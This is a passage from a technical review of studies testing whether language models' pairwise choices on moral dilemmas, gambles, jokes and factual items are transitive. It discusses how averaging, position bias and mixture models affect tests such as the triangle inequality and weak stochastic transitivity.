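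The triangle inequality requires P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) to be between 0 and 1. In the table above, this sum is 1.4 for the first wording and −0.1 for the second, so one is above the range and the other is below it. These violations cancel when the two wordings are averaged, giving a sum of 0.65, which satisfies the inequality. Averaged probabilities violate the inequality only if the average of the individual sums is outside the range.

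The weak condition behaves differently, because averaging can either create or destroy a ranking. With three options, the possible pairwise choice probabilities form a cube, and halving it along each dimension gives eight smaller cubes. In six of them the majorities follow a ranking, and in the other two they form a cycle. Contributors from the same one of those six share a ranking, and their average keeps it. Contributors from two different cubes can have an average in a third, where the majorities follow a different pattern.

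Wasson and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with two sets of values for P(x,y), P(y,z) and P(x,z). The first, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, follows the ranking x, y, z. The second, 0.2, 0.9 and 0, follows y, z, x. Their averages, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, form a cycle. Averaging has the opposite effect on the mixture test. The second set breaks the triangle inequality because 0.2 + 0.9 − 0 is 1.1, which is above the limit of 1, but the average satisfies it at 0.85.

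Averaging many sets of choice probabilities makes the mixture test very easy to pass. Suppose a researcher averages 12 sets for seven options, with each probability drawn at random between 0 and 1. In a single set, the sum in the triangle inequality has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. In the average of 12 sets, the standard deviation is only 0.14, so the limits of 0 and 1 are almost 3.5 standard deviations from the mean. The average satisfies the triangle inequalities for all 35 triples about 98 percent of the time. It meets the weak condition only 0.24 percent of the time, because either option in a pair is still equally likely to be the majority choice. Passing the mixture test after this much averaging is therefore almost uninformative, although passing the weak condition is still informative.

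### Cycles that disappear

Birnbaum's mix of two opposite cycles satisfied the triangle inequality but still showed a majority cycle. If the two cycles are equally common, the majority cycle disappears because all three choice probabilities are 0.5. These probabilities meet every stochastic transitivity condition and lie at the centre of the polytope. The chooser therefore looks indifferent between the three options, although none of its individual sets of answers fits a ranking.

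Cycles can also hide behind what looks like a clear preference. Here, a fifth of the rounds are cyclic:

| Answers in one round | Weight | x over y? | y over z? | x over z? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle: x over y, y over z, z over x | 0.2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ranking x, y, z | 0.4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ranking x, z, y | 0.2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ranking y, x, z | 0.2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pooled probability | | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

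The pooled data satisfy weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity, as well as the triangle inequality. A chooser with the fixed ranking x, y, z and a 20 percent error rate would produce the same figures.

The cyclic share could be as high as 40 percent. If 60 percent of rounds follow x, y, z and each of the two cycles accounts for 20 percent, every pair is still at 0.8. The cyclic share cannot be higher, because one cycle always includes z over x and the other always includes y over x, and each of those answers occurs in only 20 percent of rounds. More generally, if all three probabilities equal p, at most 2(1 − p) of the rounds can be cyclic, which is all of them at p = 0.5 and 20 percent at p = 0.9. Large majorities on every pair therefore limit hidden cycles much better than passing any of the four conditions does.

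### Position bias that looks like indifference

Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first. If the researcher shows x before y, y before z and x before z, the model's choices produce the ranking x, y, z, with every probability equal to 1. If the researcher reverses each pair, the choices produce the ranking z, y, x, again with every probability equal to 1. Both results meet every condition, but they only reflect the order of the options within each pair. Averaging the two results gives a probability of 0.5 for every pair.

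That figure is right in one respect, since the model has no preference based on the content of the options. But anyone who uses the model in practice will show it the options in one order and get a firm answer.

There are still good reasons to average over orders. *Prism-1* (2026), which develops a way of scoring options that does not depend on their order, notes that averaging or voting over several orders reduces order bias, although it multiplies the cost. Because an equal bonus for the first option cancels out, averaging can even recover a ranking from two orders that contradict each other. Suppose a model has scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 for x, y and z, and adds a bonus of 2 to the option that comes first:

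| | P(x,y) | P(y,z) | P(x,z) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier letter first | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.95 | x, y, z |
| Later letter first | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.27 | z, y, x |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 | x, y, z |

The two orders give opposite rankings, but their average follows the scores. A complete reversal between orders therefore doesn't prove that a model has no ranking, since it could have a weak one hidden by a strong bias.

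Pooling the orders before testing makes it impossible to tell whether the underlying choices were coherent. Song and colleagues pooled them in a study of ten Llama models, using sets of five gambles from earlier experiments on people, including Tversky's. They compared each statistical model of transitivity with an unconstrained model by calculating Bayes factors, which measure how well one model predicts the data relative to another. They counted values below 0.316 as substantial evidence against transitivity and values above 3.16 as substantial evidence for it. Only 11 of 600 Bayes factors indicated a violation, ten against the mixture model and one against the weak condition. All 11 came from versions Meta had tuned for chat or for following instructions.

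A model that always picked the first gamble would choose each gamble in 10 of the 20 pooled answers for every pair. With uniform priors, the Bayes factor for the weak condition would be 1, which is inconclusive, because the data favour no direction on any pair. For the mixture model it would be about 19, because probabilities near one half lie well inside the polytope, which covers only 5 percent of all possible probabilities for five options. Pure position bias would thus count as substantial evidence for a mixture of transitive rankings. Song and colleagues found that data from nearly all their language models generally favoured the mixture model, but the pooled data cannot show how much of this support comes from position bias.

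### Moral choices in five models

Wasson and colleagues, from the same laboratory, later kept the orders separate. Between January and April 2026 they tested Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all without reasoning. Each prompt described two moral violations and asked which was morally worse. The violations represented seven principles from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of the values behind moral judgments: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity.

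The experiment had six blocks, ordered from the most severe violations to the least. Each block had one vignette per principle, giving 21 pairs, and the models saw every pair in both orders. This produced 12 sets of 21 choice probabilities for each model, or 60 sets in total. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities from the first token of the answer, so the sets contain no sampling noise.

They applied three tests to each set. The first was the weak condition, the second required every pair to agree with one ranking with a probability of at least 0.9, and the third was the mixture test. They then averaged each model's 12 sets and repeated the tests.

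| Model | Weak condition | 0.9 test | Mixture test | Average of the 12 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | Passes weak and mixture |
| DeepSeek | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | Passes weak and mixture |
| Grok | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | Passes weak and mixture |
| Gemini | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | Passes weak and mixture |
| Llama 4 | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | Fails all three |
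| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | |

The effect of convexity is clearest for Gemini. None of its 12 sets passed the mixture test, but their average did. No model's average passed the 0.9 test. Averaging made Llama 4 look less coherent. Four of its sets had a ranking and none had more than five cyclic triples, but the average had 11 out of 35.

Sixty percent of the sets met the weak condition, while only 0.24 percent of random sets would, so the models' choices clearly have some structure. Wasson and colleagues nevertheless call it partial and unstable, mainly because swapping the two vignettes in each pair changed some of the results. They made 30 comparisons, one for each block of each model. The swap changed whether the choices met the weak condition in 8 comparisons, the result of the mixture test in 5, and either the ranking or the set of cycles in 26.

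Even among the four stable comparisons, only two gave the same ranking in both orders, and both were from GPT-5.2. The other two, one from GPT-5.2 and one from DeepSeek, gave the same cyclic triple in both orders. The triple involved the same three vignettes in both models: a staff member interrupting a mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general saying that he would never buy an American product. Neither sampling noise nor a change of order explains this cycle. It disappears in the averages, where both models rank emotional care above authority and authority above loyalty.

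### Did averaging create the rankings?

After averaging, the rankings of the four models that passed were very similar. In all four, violations of physical care ranked as the morally worst and violations of loyalty ranked last, and the rankings for GPT-5.2 and Gemini were identical. A reader who saw only the averages might conclude that models from different companies share a moral hierarchy. Wasson and colleagues call this an "aggregation artifact" and consider the structure illusory. They cite the letter by Davis-Stober and colleagues as a similar case in people, but that letter concerns the reverse effect, in which pooling creates a cycle. Tsetsos and colleagues dispute that this effect explains their own data.

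Wasson and colleagues support their reading by claiming that the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of those models' separate sets. Their detailed results contradict this for GPT-5.2, whose averaged ranking is the same as its ranking in the fourth block, in both orders. The claim holds for DeepSeek and Grok, but each model's closest separate ranking differs from its average only by a swap of two neighbouring principles.

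Counting disagreements is more informative than looking for exact matches. The table shows how many of the 21 pairs each averaged ranking orders differently from each separate ranking from the same model. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on 10.5 pairs on average.

| Model | Disagreements, original order | Disagreements, reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 | 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 |
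| DeepSeek | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 1, 2, 2, 5, 5 |
| Gemini | 2, 2, 4 | 18, 19, 20 |
| Grok | 1, 3, 6 | 17, 18, 18, 19 |

The average is a fair summary for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, because their separate rankings are variations on a common one and averaging removes some of the variation. "Illusory" is too strong a word for these two models, although the average still hides the cycle in the second block.

The word "incoherent" fits Gemini and Grok much better. Their averaged rankings resemble their choices in the original order and are close to the opposite of their choices in the reversed order. In Gemini's fifth block, the vignette of a man whipping his pony ranks first under the original order and last under the reversed order, while the vignette of a coach celebrating with the opposing team moves from last to first. No one could predict Gemini's choice between these two from its average without knowing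 which vignette came first in the question.

A strong position bias combined with a weak ranking could produce reversals like these, as in the earlier example where the first option got a bonus. But if the principles always appeared in the same sequence, Grok should favour the same principle in every block for each pair that reverses, and it does not. In the original order, Grok ranked liberty above physical care in the first block and below it in the fourth, and swapping the vignettes reversed both results. Either the sequence changed between blocks or position bias is not the whole explanation. Wasson and colleagues have published the choice probabilities, so other researchers can check.

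The agreement among the averages may also have a simpler source than shared moral principles. Human raters had scored how wrong each vignette was on a five-point scale, and the blocks did not match the principles perfectly on severity. Averaged over the six blocks, the ratings run from 3.15 for physical care down to 2.10 for loyalty:

| Principle | Mean human rating | Place in GPT-5.2's and Gemini's averaged ranking |
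|---|---|---|
| Physical care | 3.15 | 1 |
| Sanctity | 3.13 | 2 |
| Emotional care | 3.00 | 5 |
| Fairness | 2.97 | 4 |
| Liberty | 2.65 | 3 |
| Authority | 2.50 | 6 |
| Loyalty | 2.10 | 7 |

The two rankings agree on 18 of the 21 pairs. Models that judged only how severe each act was, without weighing any principles, would produce much the same result. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that severity may affect the rankings, so they keep the ranking analysis separate from the tests of transitivity. The agreement suggests that the averages reflect something real, but what they reflect may have little to do with how the models rank loyalty against care in general.

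### Variation between blocks

Changing an answer when the vignettes swap places is inconsistent by most standards, but changing a ranking from block to block may not be. In the first block, the liberty vignette describes a man who stops his wife from leaving home or seeing other people, and GPT-5.2 ranked it worst. In the last block, it describes a father who requires his son to become an airline pilot like him, and GPT-5.2 ranked it third. Many people would do the same. Wasson and colleagues accept that such changes may be reasonable and leave it to experts on morality to decide which ones are desirable.

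The two kinds of averaging in this study need different justifications. Averaging over order combines answers to the same question, and the only doubt is whether the bias cancels properly. Averaging over blocks combines answers to different questions, on the assumption that each vignette measures only its principle. Wasson and colleagues did not check whether the models would assign the vignettes to the same principles as people do. That assumption matters less for the tests on separate sets, which check only whether 21 comparisons among seven specific acts fit a ranking.

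### Passing and failing by a hair

The low pass rate on the mixture test contrasts with the finding of Chawla and colleagues that mixtures of orderings often predict models' choices better than a single scale. But the test gives only a pass or a fail, so the low rate is weaker evidence against several consistent characters than it may seem. For example, a model that chooses x over y with probability 0.99, y over z with 0.99 and x over z with 0.95 is about as close to a firm ranking as real data get, yet it fails because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.95 is 1.03, which is above the limit of 1.

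Similarly, at least three of the eight sets in the study that passed the 0.9 test failed the mixture test. A set that passes the 0.9 test is always close to the polytope, because its ranking is one of the polytope's corners and, by definition, none of its choice probabilities differs from that corner by more than 0.1. The number of sets that pass the mixture test therefore depends on how much deviation the test tolerates, and Wasson and colleagues leave a blank placeholder in their paper where the tolerance should be. The 47 failures are all counted equally, though some may be trivial and others serious.

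This also complicates the comparison with people. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (2025), whose design Wasson and colleagues followed, tested 28 people and found them all consistent with both the weak condition and the mixture model. A stricter model with tight limits on errors fit poorly, much as most of the language models did poorly on the 0.9 test. But researchers can only estimate a person's choice probabilities from a limited number of answers, and a statistical test does not reject a model for a deviation of 0.03. Wasson and colleagues also list that study among those that aggregate responses, and aggregation makes the mixture test easier to pass. The gap between 28 out of 28 people and 13 out of 60 sets partly reflects these differences in method.

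A measure of distance would help if it had a clear meaning. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* by Kalenscher and colleagues, objected to that paper's numerical "index of intransitivity" because it was not based on a model of choice. Distance from the polytope avoids this problem because it measures how much the choice probabilities would have to change to fit some mixture of rankings. The linear program that Wasson and colleagues used could compute this distance with little extra work, by finding the smallest tolerance at which each set passes.

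None of these results cover models that reason before they answer. Wasson and colleagues note that models allowed to elaborate have reached different conclusions in other studies. To test whether deliberation makes choices more orderly, researchers would have to sample many full answers to each prompt. They would then have to pool again, but they could pool only repeated answers to the same prompt with the options in the same order.

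## Whether language models choose like mixtures of consistent characters

Several consistent characters and one noisy chooser can produce the same three majorities, but these two explanations often make different predictions when there are many options. Chawla and colleagues compared them on seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models judged which of two jokes is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities has more inhabitants and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 options, giving 1,225 pairs. The city and isotope questions have correct answers, so they test the method on judgments that don't depend on values.

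Each pair appeared under four wordings and in both orders, giving 9,800 prompts per task before repetition. Two of the four wordings gave the model a role, such as professional comedian in the joke task. The models ran at their default temperatures, and Chawla and colleagues recorded only the final choice, after any reasoning.

### How far the choices depart from a single scale

Chawla and colleagues first asked whether one score per option, with independent and identical noise, could explain the choices. Such a chooser must meet the strong condition, so they measured how badly the choices break it. They ranked the 50 options by average win rate, also called the Borda count, and took every set of three options i, j and k in that order. The deficit of a triple is the amount by which P(i,k) falls short of the larger of the other two probabilities:

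deficit = max(P(i,j), P(j,k)) − P(i,k), or 0 if this is negative

If P(i,j) is 0.6, P(j,k) is 0.8 and P(i,k) is 0.7, the deficit is 0.1. The test statistic is the average deficit over all 19,600 triples.

This statistic can miss a cycle because it looks at each triple in only one order. The earlier three-character example had P(x,y) = 0.65, P(y,z) = 0.75 and P(z,x) = 0.60, which gives average win rates of 0.55 for y, 0.525 for x and 0.425 for z. Ranked by win rate, y and z are the two extremes, and P(y,z) is the largest of the three probabilities, so the deficit is zero. Missing some cycles makes the test less sensitive but does not create false positives.

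Sampling noise produces deficits even when the chooser meets the strong condition. To estimate their size, Chawla and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts P(i,j) from the difference between the average win rates of i and j. The curve could take any shape that never falls and equals one half at a difference of zero. They used its predictions to simulate 1,000 data sets, each with as many answers per pair as the real one. The p value is the share of simulated data sets whose deficit is at least as large as the real one, and the excess is the real deficit minus the simulated average.

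With all answers pooled, nearly every model-task pair had a significant excess. Pooling different wordings could have caused this, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The table shows the median excess across these eight combinations.

| Model | Jokes | Moral Machine | Cities | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0115 | 0.0259 | 0.0167 | 0.0192 |
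| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.0240 | 0.0776 | 0.0168 | 0.0214 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0113 | 0.0329 | 0.0112 | 0.0308 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.0275 | 0.0864 | 0.0241 | 0.0414 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.0577 | 0.0924 | 0.0633 | 0.0771 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0379 | 0.0393 | 0.0303 | 0.0551 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.0172 | 0.0859 | 0.0002 | not reported |

For all 27 combinations in the table, the excess was positive and significant at the 5 percent level in all eight conditions. Chawla and colleagues claim significance at the 1 percent level in their main text, but their detailed results establish only the 5 percent level. At either level, pooling across wordings and orders cannot fully explain the excess.

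The simulated baseline is only approximate. On a single scale, P(i,j) depends on the difference in scores, but two pairs with the same difference in average win rate can have very different score differences. Suppose 47 options have a Bradley–Terry score of 0, one has 0.12, and two have 4 and 6. The two strongest options differ by about 0.03 in average win rate, as do the option at 0.12 and any option at 0. But the better option wins 88 percent of the time in the top pair and only 53 percent in the other. No curve based on the difference in average win rate alone can fit both pairs, so the baseline may predict the wrong amount of sampling noise. This error is unlikely to explain the largest excesses, but it could matter for the smallest. Chawla and colleagues do not report how often their test wrongly rejects choices simulated from a known single scale.

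The option labels are a more serious concern. Chawla and colleagues labelled the two options with random letters, and their published pseudocode draws the letters once per pair and keeps them for every wording, order and sample. Any bias towards certain letters would therefore not average out. Suppose a model is indifferent between x, y and z but favours letters earlier in the alphabet. The winner of each pair is then random, a quarter of all triples form cycles, and the same cycles appear under every wording and order. Chawla and colleagues count random labels as a control for label bias, but they did not repeat the test with fixed labels. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, some of the excess could come from the letters.

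### The mixture model step by step

To test for several rankings, Chawla and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model. They first allowed for random answers, because models sometimes refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases and may state that they are picking at random. With probability α the chooser flips a coin, and otherwise it follows the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(x,y) = α/2 + (1 − α) × σ(θ(x) − θ(y))

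Here σ is the logistic function and θ(x) is the score of x. If α is 0.2, every choice probability is between 0.1 and 0.9, however far apart the scores are.

They then allowed up to five components, each with its own scores and its own rate of random answers. If component k has weight π(k), the choice probability is

P(x,y) = the sum over k of π(k) × [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × σ(θₖ(x) − θₖ(y))]

Each component represents a character, and the mixture model draws a new component for every answer. The fit uses only the number of wins in each pair, so it could not detect a character that persisted across several questions.

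Chawla and colleagues also estimated the number of components as part of the fit, using a Dirichlet process prior. This prior gives the first component a random share of the total weight, the next a random share of what is left, and so on. The parameter γ controls the size of the shares. When γ is 0.5, one of the two values in their recovery tests, the first three expected weights are 0.67, 0.22 and 0.07. The prior therefore favours a few large components, although enough data can override it.

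They summarise the result as an effective component count:

effective count = exp(−the sum over k of π(k) × ln π(k))

Two equal components give a count of 2, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give only 1.38.

To check the method, Chawla and colleagues generated artificial data from the model and tried to recover the components. With one component, the correlation between the true and estimated scores was 1.00. In an example with five components, it was 0.95, and most of the error was in the components with the lowest weights. Recovery failed when random answers dominated or when many components had similar scores. They describe recovery as faithful for up to four components, but the reported tests used one, two, three and five.

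These tests show that the method can find components when the mixture model is correct, but not what it finds when the choices come from a different process, such as a single scale with more noise for some options than for others.

### How many components the models needed

The table gives the effective component counts. An asterisk marks fits that failed Chawla and colleagues' convergence checks, so those estimates may be unreliable.

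| Chooser | Jokes | Moral Machine | Cities | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.00 | 3.86 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1.64* | 4.89 | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.49* | 2.43 | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.88 | 2.81* | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.00 | 2.85 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Humans | – | 2.57 | – | – |

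Nine of the 28 fits to language models have essentially one component. DeepSeek-R1's count of 4.89 on the Moral Machine is almost the maximum of 5, so the true number could be higher. Four fits have counts above 4, which requires all five components, and recovery was least accurate with five components.

The human Moral Machine data are a useful comparison because they certainly come from many people. The fit assigns 59 percent of the human choices to a component that favors sparing children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals. Another 26 percent belong to a component that favors doctors and executives over children and pregnant women, and the last 15 percent to one that Chawla and colleagues do not interpret. Because these percentages are shares of answers rather than of people, researchers would have to check whether the same person's answers tend to fall in the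 same component to find out whether the components correspond to groups of people.

Gemma 4 31B has a single component on this task, and its ranking correlates at 0.68 with the largest human component. Gemma 3 12B has two, and neither resembles either of the two larger human components. One of them favors saving a pregnant woman but sacrificing a child in a stroller. The overall rankings of the two Gemma models barely correlate (0.06). Chawla and colleagues conclude that the newer and larger model succeeds at alignment where the older one did not. But the models differ in both size and generation, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. A model that matches only the largest human component also leaves out the other 41 percent of human choices.

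Several components also appear in the factual tasks, where differences in values cannot explain them. In DeepSeek-R1's answers about cities, two components with a combined weight of 41 percent rank Denver third, almost level with New York, while the largest component ranks it 41st. Denver is the 19th largest city in the country. Qwen 2.5's data shows a similar problem with Louisville. These components look more like uncertainty about particular cities than like characters with different outlooks.

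Chawla and colleagues accept this and call it "structured confusion". They suggest that, for half-lives, models with partial knowledge show several components, while models with no knowledge show a single uninformative ranking. One component could therefore mean either a firm view or ignorance, and three components could mean three sets of values or confusion about a few items.

### Do the components represent characters?

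The results for Gemma 4 31B on the Moral Machine show that violations of the strong condition are not evidence of several characters. The model's choices violate the condition in all eight combinations of wording and order, with a median excess of 0.0329, yet the fit finds only one component. A single component satisfies the strong condition exactly, even with random answers added, so the fitted model does not explain the violations.

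The same is true more widely. The median excess is 0.0275 for the nine single-component fits and 0.034 for the others with a reported excess. OLMo's choices about half-lives have one component and an excess of 0.0771, while GPT-OSS's choices on the Moral Machine have almost four and an excess of only 0.0259. The excess comes from separate conditions and the component count from pooled answers, so the two need not match closely. But if several characters were the main source of the violations, we would expect a much larger difference between the medians.

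One rival explanation is a Thurstone model in which some options have more variable utilities than others. Such a model can also violate the strong condition, and Denver seems to be one of the more variable options. If a language model's estimates of Denver's size vary widely but its estimates for other cities vary much less, Denver will sometimes beat much larger cities and sometimes lose to much smaller ones. A mixture can reproduce this pattern with one component that ranks Denver high and another that ranks it low. With 50 options, the Thurstone model has 98 free parameters, while a five-component mixture has 254. Mazeika and colleagues had already applied this kind of Thurstone model to language models, but Chawla and colleagues compared their mixture only with single-scale models whose noise is the same for every option.

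The components may also reflect the prompts. Chawla and colleagues tested the strong condition within each wording and order, but they fitted the mixture to all the answers together, and half of those answers came from prompts that assigned a role. If a model judged jokes differently in the role of a comedian, the fit could assign one component to the prompts with a role and another to those without. Such components would describe real differences in the model's choices, but the researchers' prompts would have caused those differences.

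Pooling the two orders could also add components, because it changes how choice probabilities depend on scores. Suppose a model scores options on a single scale but adds a bonus of 3 to whichever option comes first. Averaged over both orders, a score difference of 1 gives a choice probability of 0.55, and a difference of 5 gives 0.94. A Bradley–Terry model that matched the 0.55 would predict only 0.73 for the larger difference. Extra components can reduce this mismatch if they rank close options differently but distant options the same way. Fitting the mixture separately within each wording and order would avoid both problems, although each fit would have only an eighth of the data.

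The best evidence for the mixture is how well it predicts choices it was not fitted to. Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs into five groups and predicted the choices in each group from models fitted to the other four. The mixture matched or beat both single-scale models in most cases, with the largest gains for the Moral Machine and half-lives. More parameters do not guarantee better predictions of new pairs, so the choices in these tasks must contain patterns that a single scale with logistic noise does not capture.

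The gains were small or absent for jokes and cities. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the fits for those tasks having close to one component, but they report component counts above 1.6 for five of the seven language models on jokes and above 2 for four of them on cities. In those cases, the extra components apparently did little to help predict new choices. Even where they helped, the comparison does not show that components are the right explanation, since other flexible statistical models might predict as well or better.

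The triangle inequalities provide a more direct test. A Bradley–Terry chooser and a chooser that flips coins are both special cases of a mixture of rankings. Chawla and colleagues' model combines the two, so it must satisfy every triangle inequality, whatever its scores and weights. With 50 options there are 39,200 of these inequalities, and a clear violation of any of them would rule out the whole family of models.

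Chawla and colleagues did not test the inequalities, although their example suggests that some may be close to failing. GPT-OSS 20B's cycle included a strong preference for sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. If the probability of that choice were 0.95, a mixture of consistent characters could produce the cycle only if the other two probabilities added up to at most 1.05, so both of those majorities would have to be very narrow.

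Independent evidence about the components would also help. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for topics in the models' written reasoning or examining their internal activity. Researchers can also create characters deliberately. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) gave 15 persona descriptions to Gemma 3 27B and used 500 tasks to fit a separate utility scale for each persona, plus one for the model without a persona. The scales differed enough to sort into clusters, from which the researchers chose six contrasting personas.

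This shows that prompts can give one language model several different sets of preferences, but not that the model switches between them when nobody assigns a persona. However, researchers could pool answers from known personas in known proportions and check whether a mixture model recovers them. Unlike data simulated from the mixture model, these answers would contain the letter biases, similarity effects and uneven noise of a real language model.

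### Llama models and gambles

Song and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about coherence in 2025. They tested ten models, which were the base and the chat- or instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion). They used five sets of five gambles, three from Tversky's work and two from a later experiment on people. Each pair of gambles appeared in both orders and in six prompt formats, which differed in how they wrote the prize and the chance of winning. With ten random seeds, this came to 60,000 choices.

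The models had to answer with a single token that completed a sentence about which gamble they chose. Without this restriction, some base models rambled, including one that wrote that it chose the first gamble, then the second, then neither.

Of the 11 results that counted against transitivity, seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and six came from prompts that gave the chance of winning as a percentage and the prize with a dollar sign. All 11 came from tuned models, and Song and colleagues suggest that tuning may have made the answers more variable. But the other four tuned models had only four violations in 240 tests, which is weak evidence about tuning in general.

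Tuning could also have the opposite effect and make choices more decisive. Choice probabilities near one half always satisfy the triangle inequality, so the lack of violations among base models may only reflect weak preferences or a strong position bias.

*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026), a follow-up study, suggests a different conclusion. The researchers applied the same gambles and formats to 20 open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and Google. This time they read the choice probabilities from the first token, varied the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, and tested whether giving a model a record of its ten latest choices affected its consistency. They report "substantial and systematic transitivity violations in many models". The journal *Computational Brain & Behavior* has accepted the study under a different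 title.

They also added versions of the weak condition with thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. With the 0.9 threshold, if P(x,y) and P(y,z) are both at least 0.9, P(x,z) must be too. A model whose probabilities never reach 0.9 satisfies this automatically, so the condition tests only confident models.

Temperature can change whether a model passes the mixture test even when its preferred options stay the same. Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.8 at temperature 1. These probabilities add up to 2.4, and a mixture of rankings can produce at most 2. At temperature 2, the odds for each choice fall from 4:1 to 2:1, so each probability is 2/3 and the sum is exactly 2. The model now passes, although its preferences still form the same cycle. A pass at a high temperature may therefore only mean that the answers have become more random.

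### Why the studies point in different directions

| Study | Models | Options | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chawla and colleagues | Seven open-weight models | 50 jokes, people, cities or isotopes | Strong condition fails; a mixture often predicts better than one scale |
| Song and colleagues, 2025 | Ten Llama 2 and 3 models | Five gambles | Transitivity mostly holds |
| Song and colleagues, 2026 | 20 open-weight models | Five gambles | Substantial violations in many models |
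| Wasson and colleagues | Five widely used models, including GPT-5.2 | Seven moral violations | 13 of 60 sets pass the mixture test |

The results differ partly because Chawla and colleagues tested whether a mixture predicts choices better than a single scale, while Wasson and colleagues tested whether some mixture reproduces the choices almost exactly. Suppose P(x,y) and P(y,z) are both 0.85 and P(x,z) is 0.60. These probabilities break the triangle inequality, because 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.60 is 1.10, which is more than 1. The best single-scale (Bradley–Terry) fit gives 0.66, 0.66 and 0.79, missing each probability by 0.19. The nearest mixture gives 0.82, 0.82 and 0.63, missing each by only 0.03. A mixture can therefore predict choices much better than a single scale without reproducing them almost exactly, so the low pass rate that Wasson and colleagues found does not contradict the predictive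 gains that Chawla and colleagues report.

In 2025, Song and colleagues had only 20 answers per pair and required substantial evidence before they counted a violation. First-token probabilities have no sampling noise, so checking them directly can detect even a tiny violation. This may partly explain why a study of the same gambles reached such different conclusions a year later, although that study also covered more models and a wide range of temperatures.

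The studies also pooled different amounts of data, and pooling makes the mixture test easier to pass. Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately, the 2025 study combined both orders, and Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to answers from both orders and all four wordings.

The studies also differ in whether the models reasoned before answering. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off, and the 2025 study allowed only one token. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Tak and colleagues tested transitivity and other axioms of expected utility theory. They found widespread violations, but models that used more reasoning tokens complied much better.

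The study by Chawla and colleagues gives only indirect evidence on how reasoning affects the excess. Qwen 3.6 took the most computing time, which suggests long reasoning. It had almost no excess for cities but one of the largest on the Moral Machine. OLMo 3 is also a reasoning model, but it probably wrote little reasoning, because its runs took less than an hour on two graphics processors, compared with 44 hours on one for DeepSeek-R1. OLMo 3 had the largest reported excess on all four tasks. Reasoning may help a model recall facts consistently without making its moral choices consistent. But these models differ in many other ways, and only comparing the same model with reasoning on and off could isolate the effect.

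Cycles can also arise more easily in some tasks than in others. A model that always chooses the larger prize ranks Tversky's gambles consistently, and so does one that always chooses the better chance of winning. These two rankings are exact opposites, so a model that switches between the rules still passes both the weak condition and the mixture test. As printed, one gamble set in the 2025 study also includes two gambles with both a smaller prize and a lower chance of winning than a third, which makes the set easier to rank. The Moral Machine options differ in age, sex, occupation and whether the person is crossing legally, so a model can compare them in many more ways. This task had the largest reported excess for six of the seven models that Chawla and colleagues tested.

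None of these studies covers the strongest models available in autumn 2026. Chawla and colleagues chose open-weight models so that others could reproduce the results, and Song and colleagues excluded commercial models partly for the same reason. Wasson and colleagues included commercial models but could use only those that disclose token probabilities. GPT-5.2 gave the most consistent choices of their five models. Gemma 4 31B needed fewer components than Gemma 3 12B on the Moral Machine but more on jokes. These results are too limited to predict how stronger models would behave. Chawla and colleagues' method needs only text answers, so the main obstacle to testing such models is the cost of at least 9,800 prompts per task.

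## What coherence metrics can and cannot show

Many studies of language models report a coherence metric, a single score for how well a model's choices fit one ranking or utility scale. Mazeika and colleagues take high scores as evidence that language models have value systems, which become more coherent as the models improve. But several of the choosers described so far can get the same high score for different reasons.

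### From 20 answers to a utility scale

Mazeika and colleagues assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth, and tested 23 models. They asked about each selected pair of outcomes ten times in each order.

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. By default, the procedure covers about 9,000 of them, or 7 percent. It starts with a random set of pairs and fits a Thurstone model. It then repeatedly adds pairs of outcomes that have close fitted means and few comparisons so far, and refits the model.

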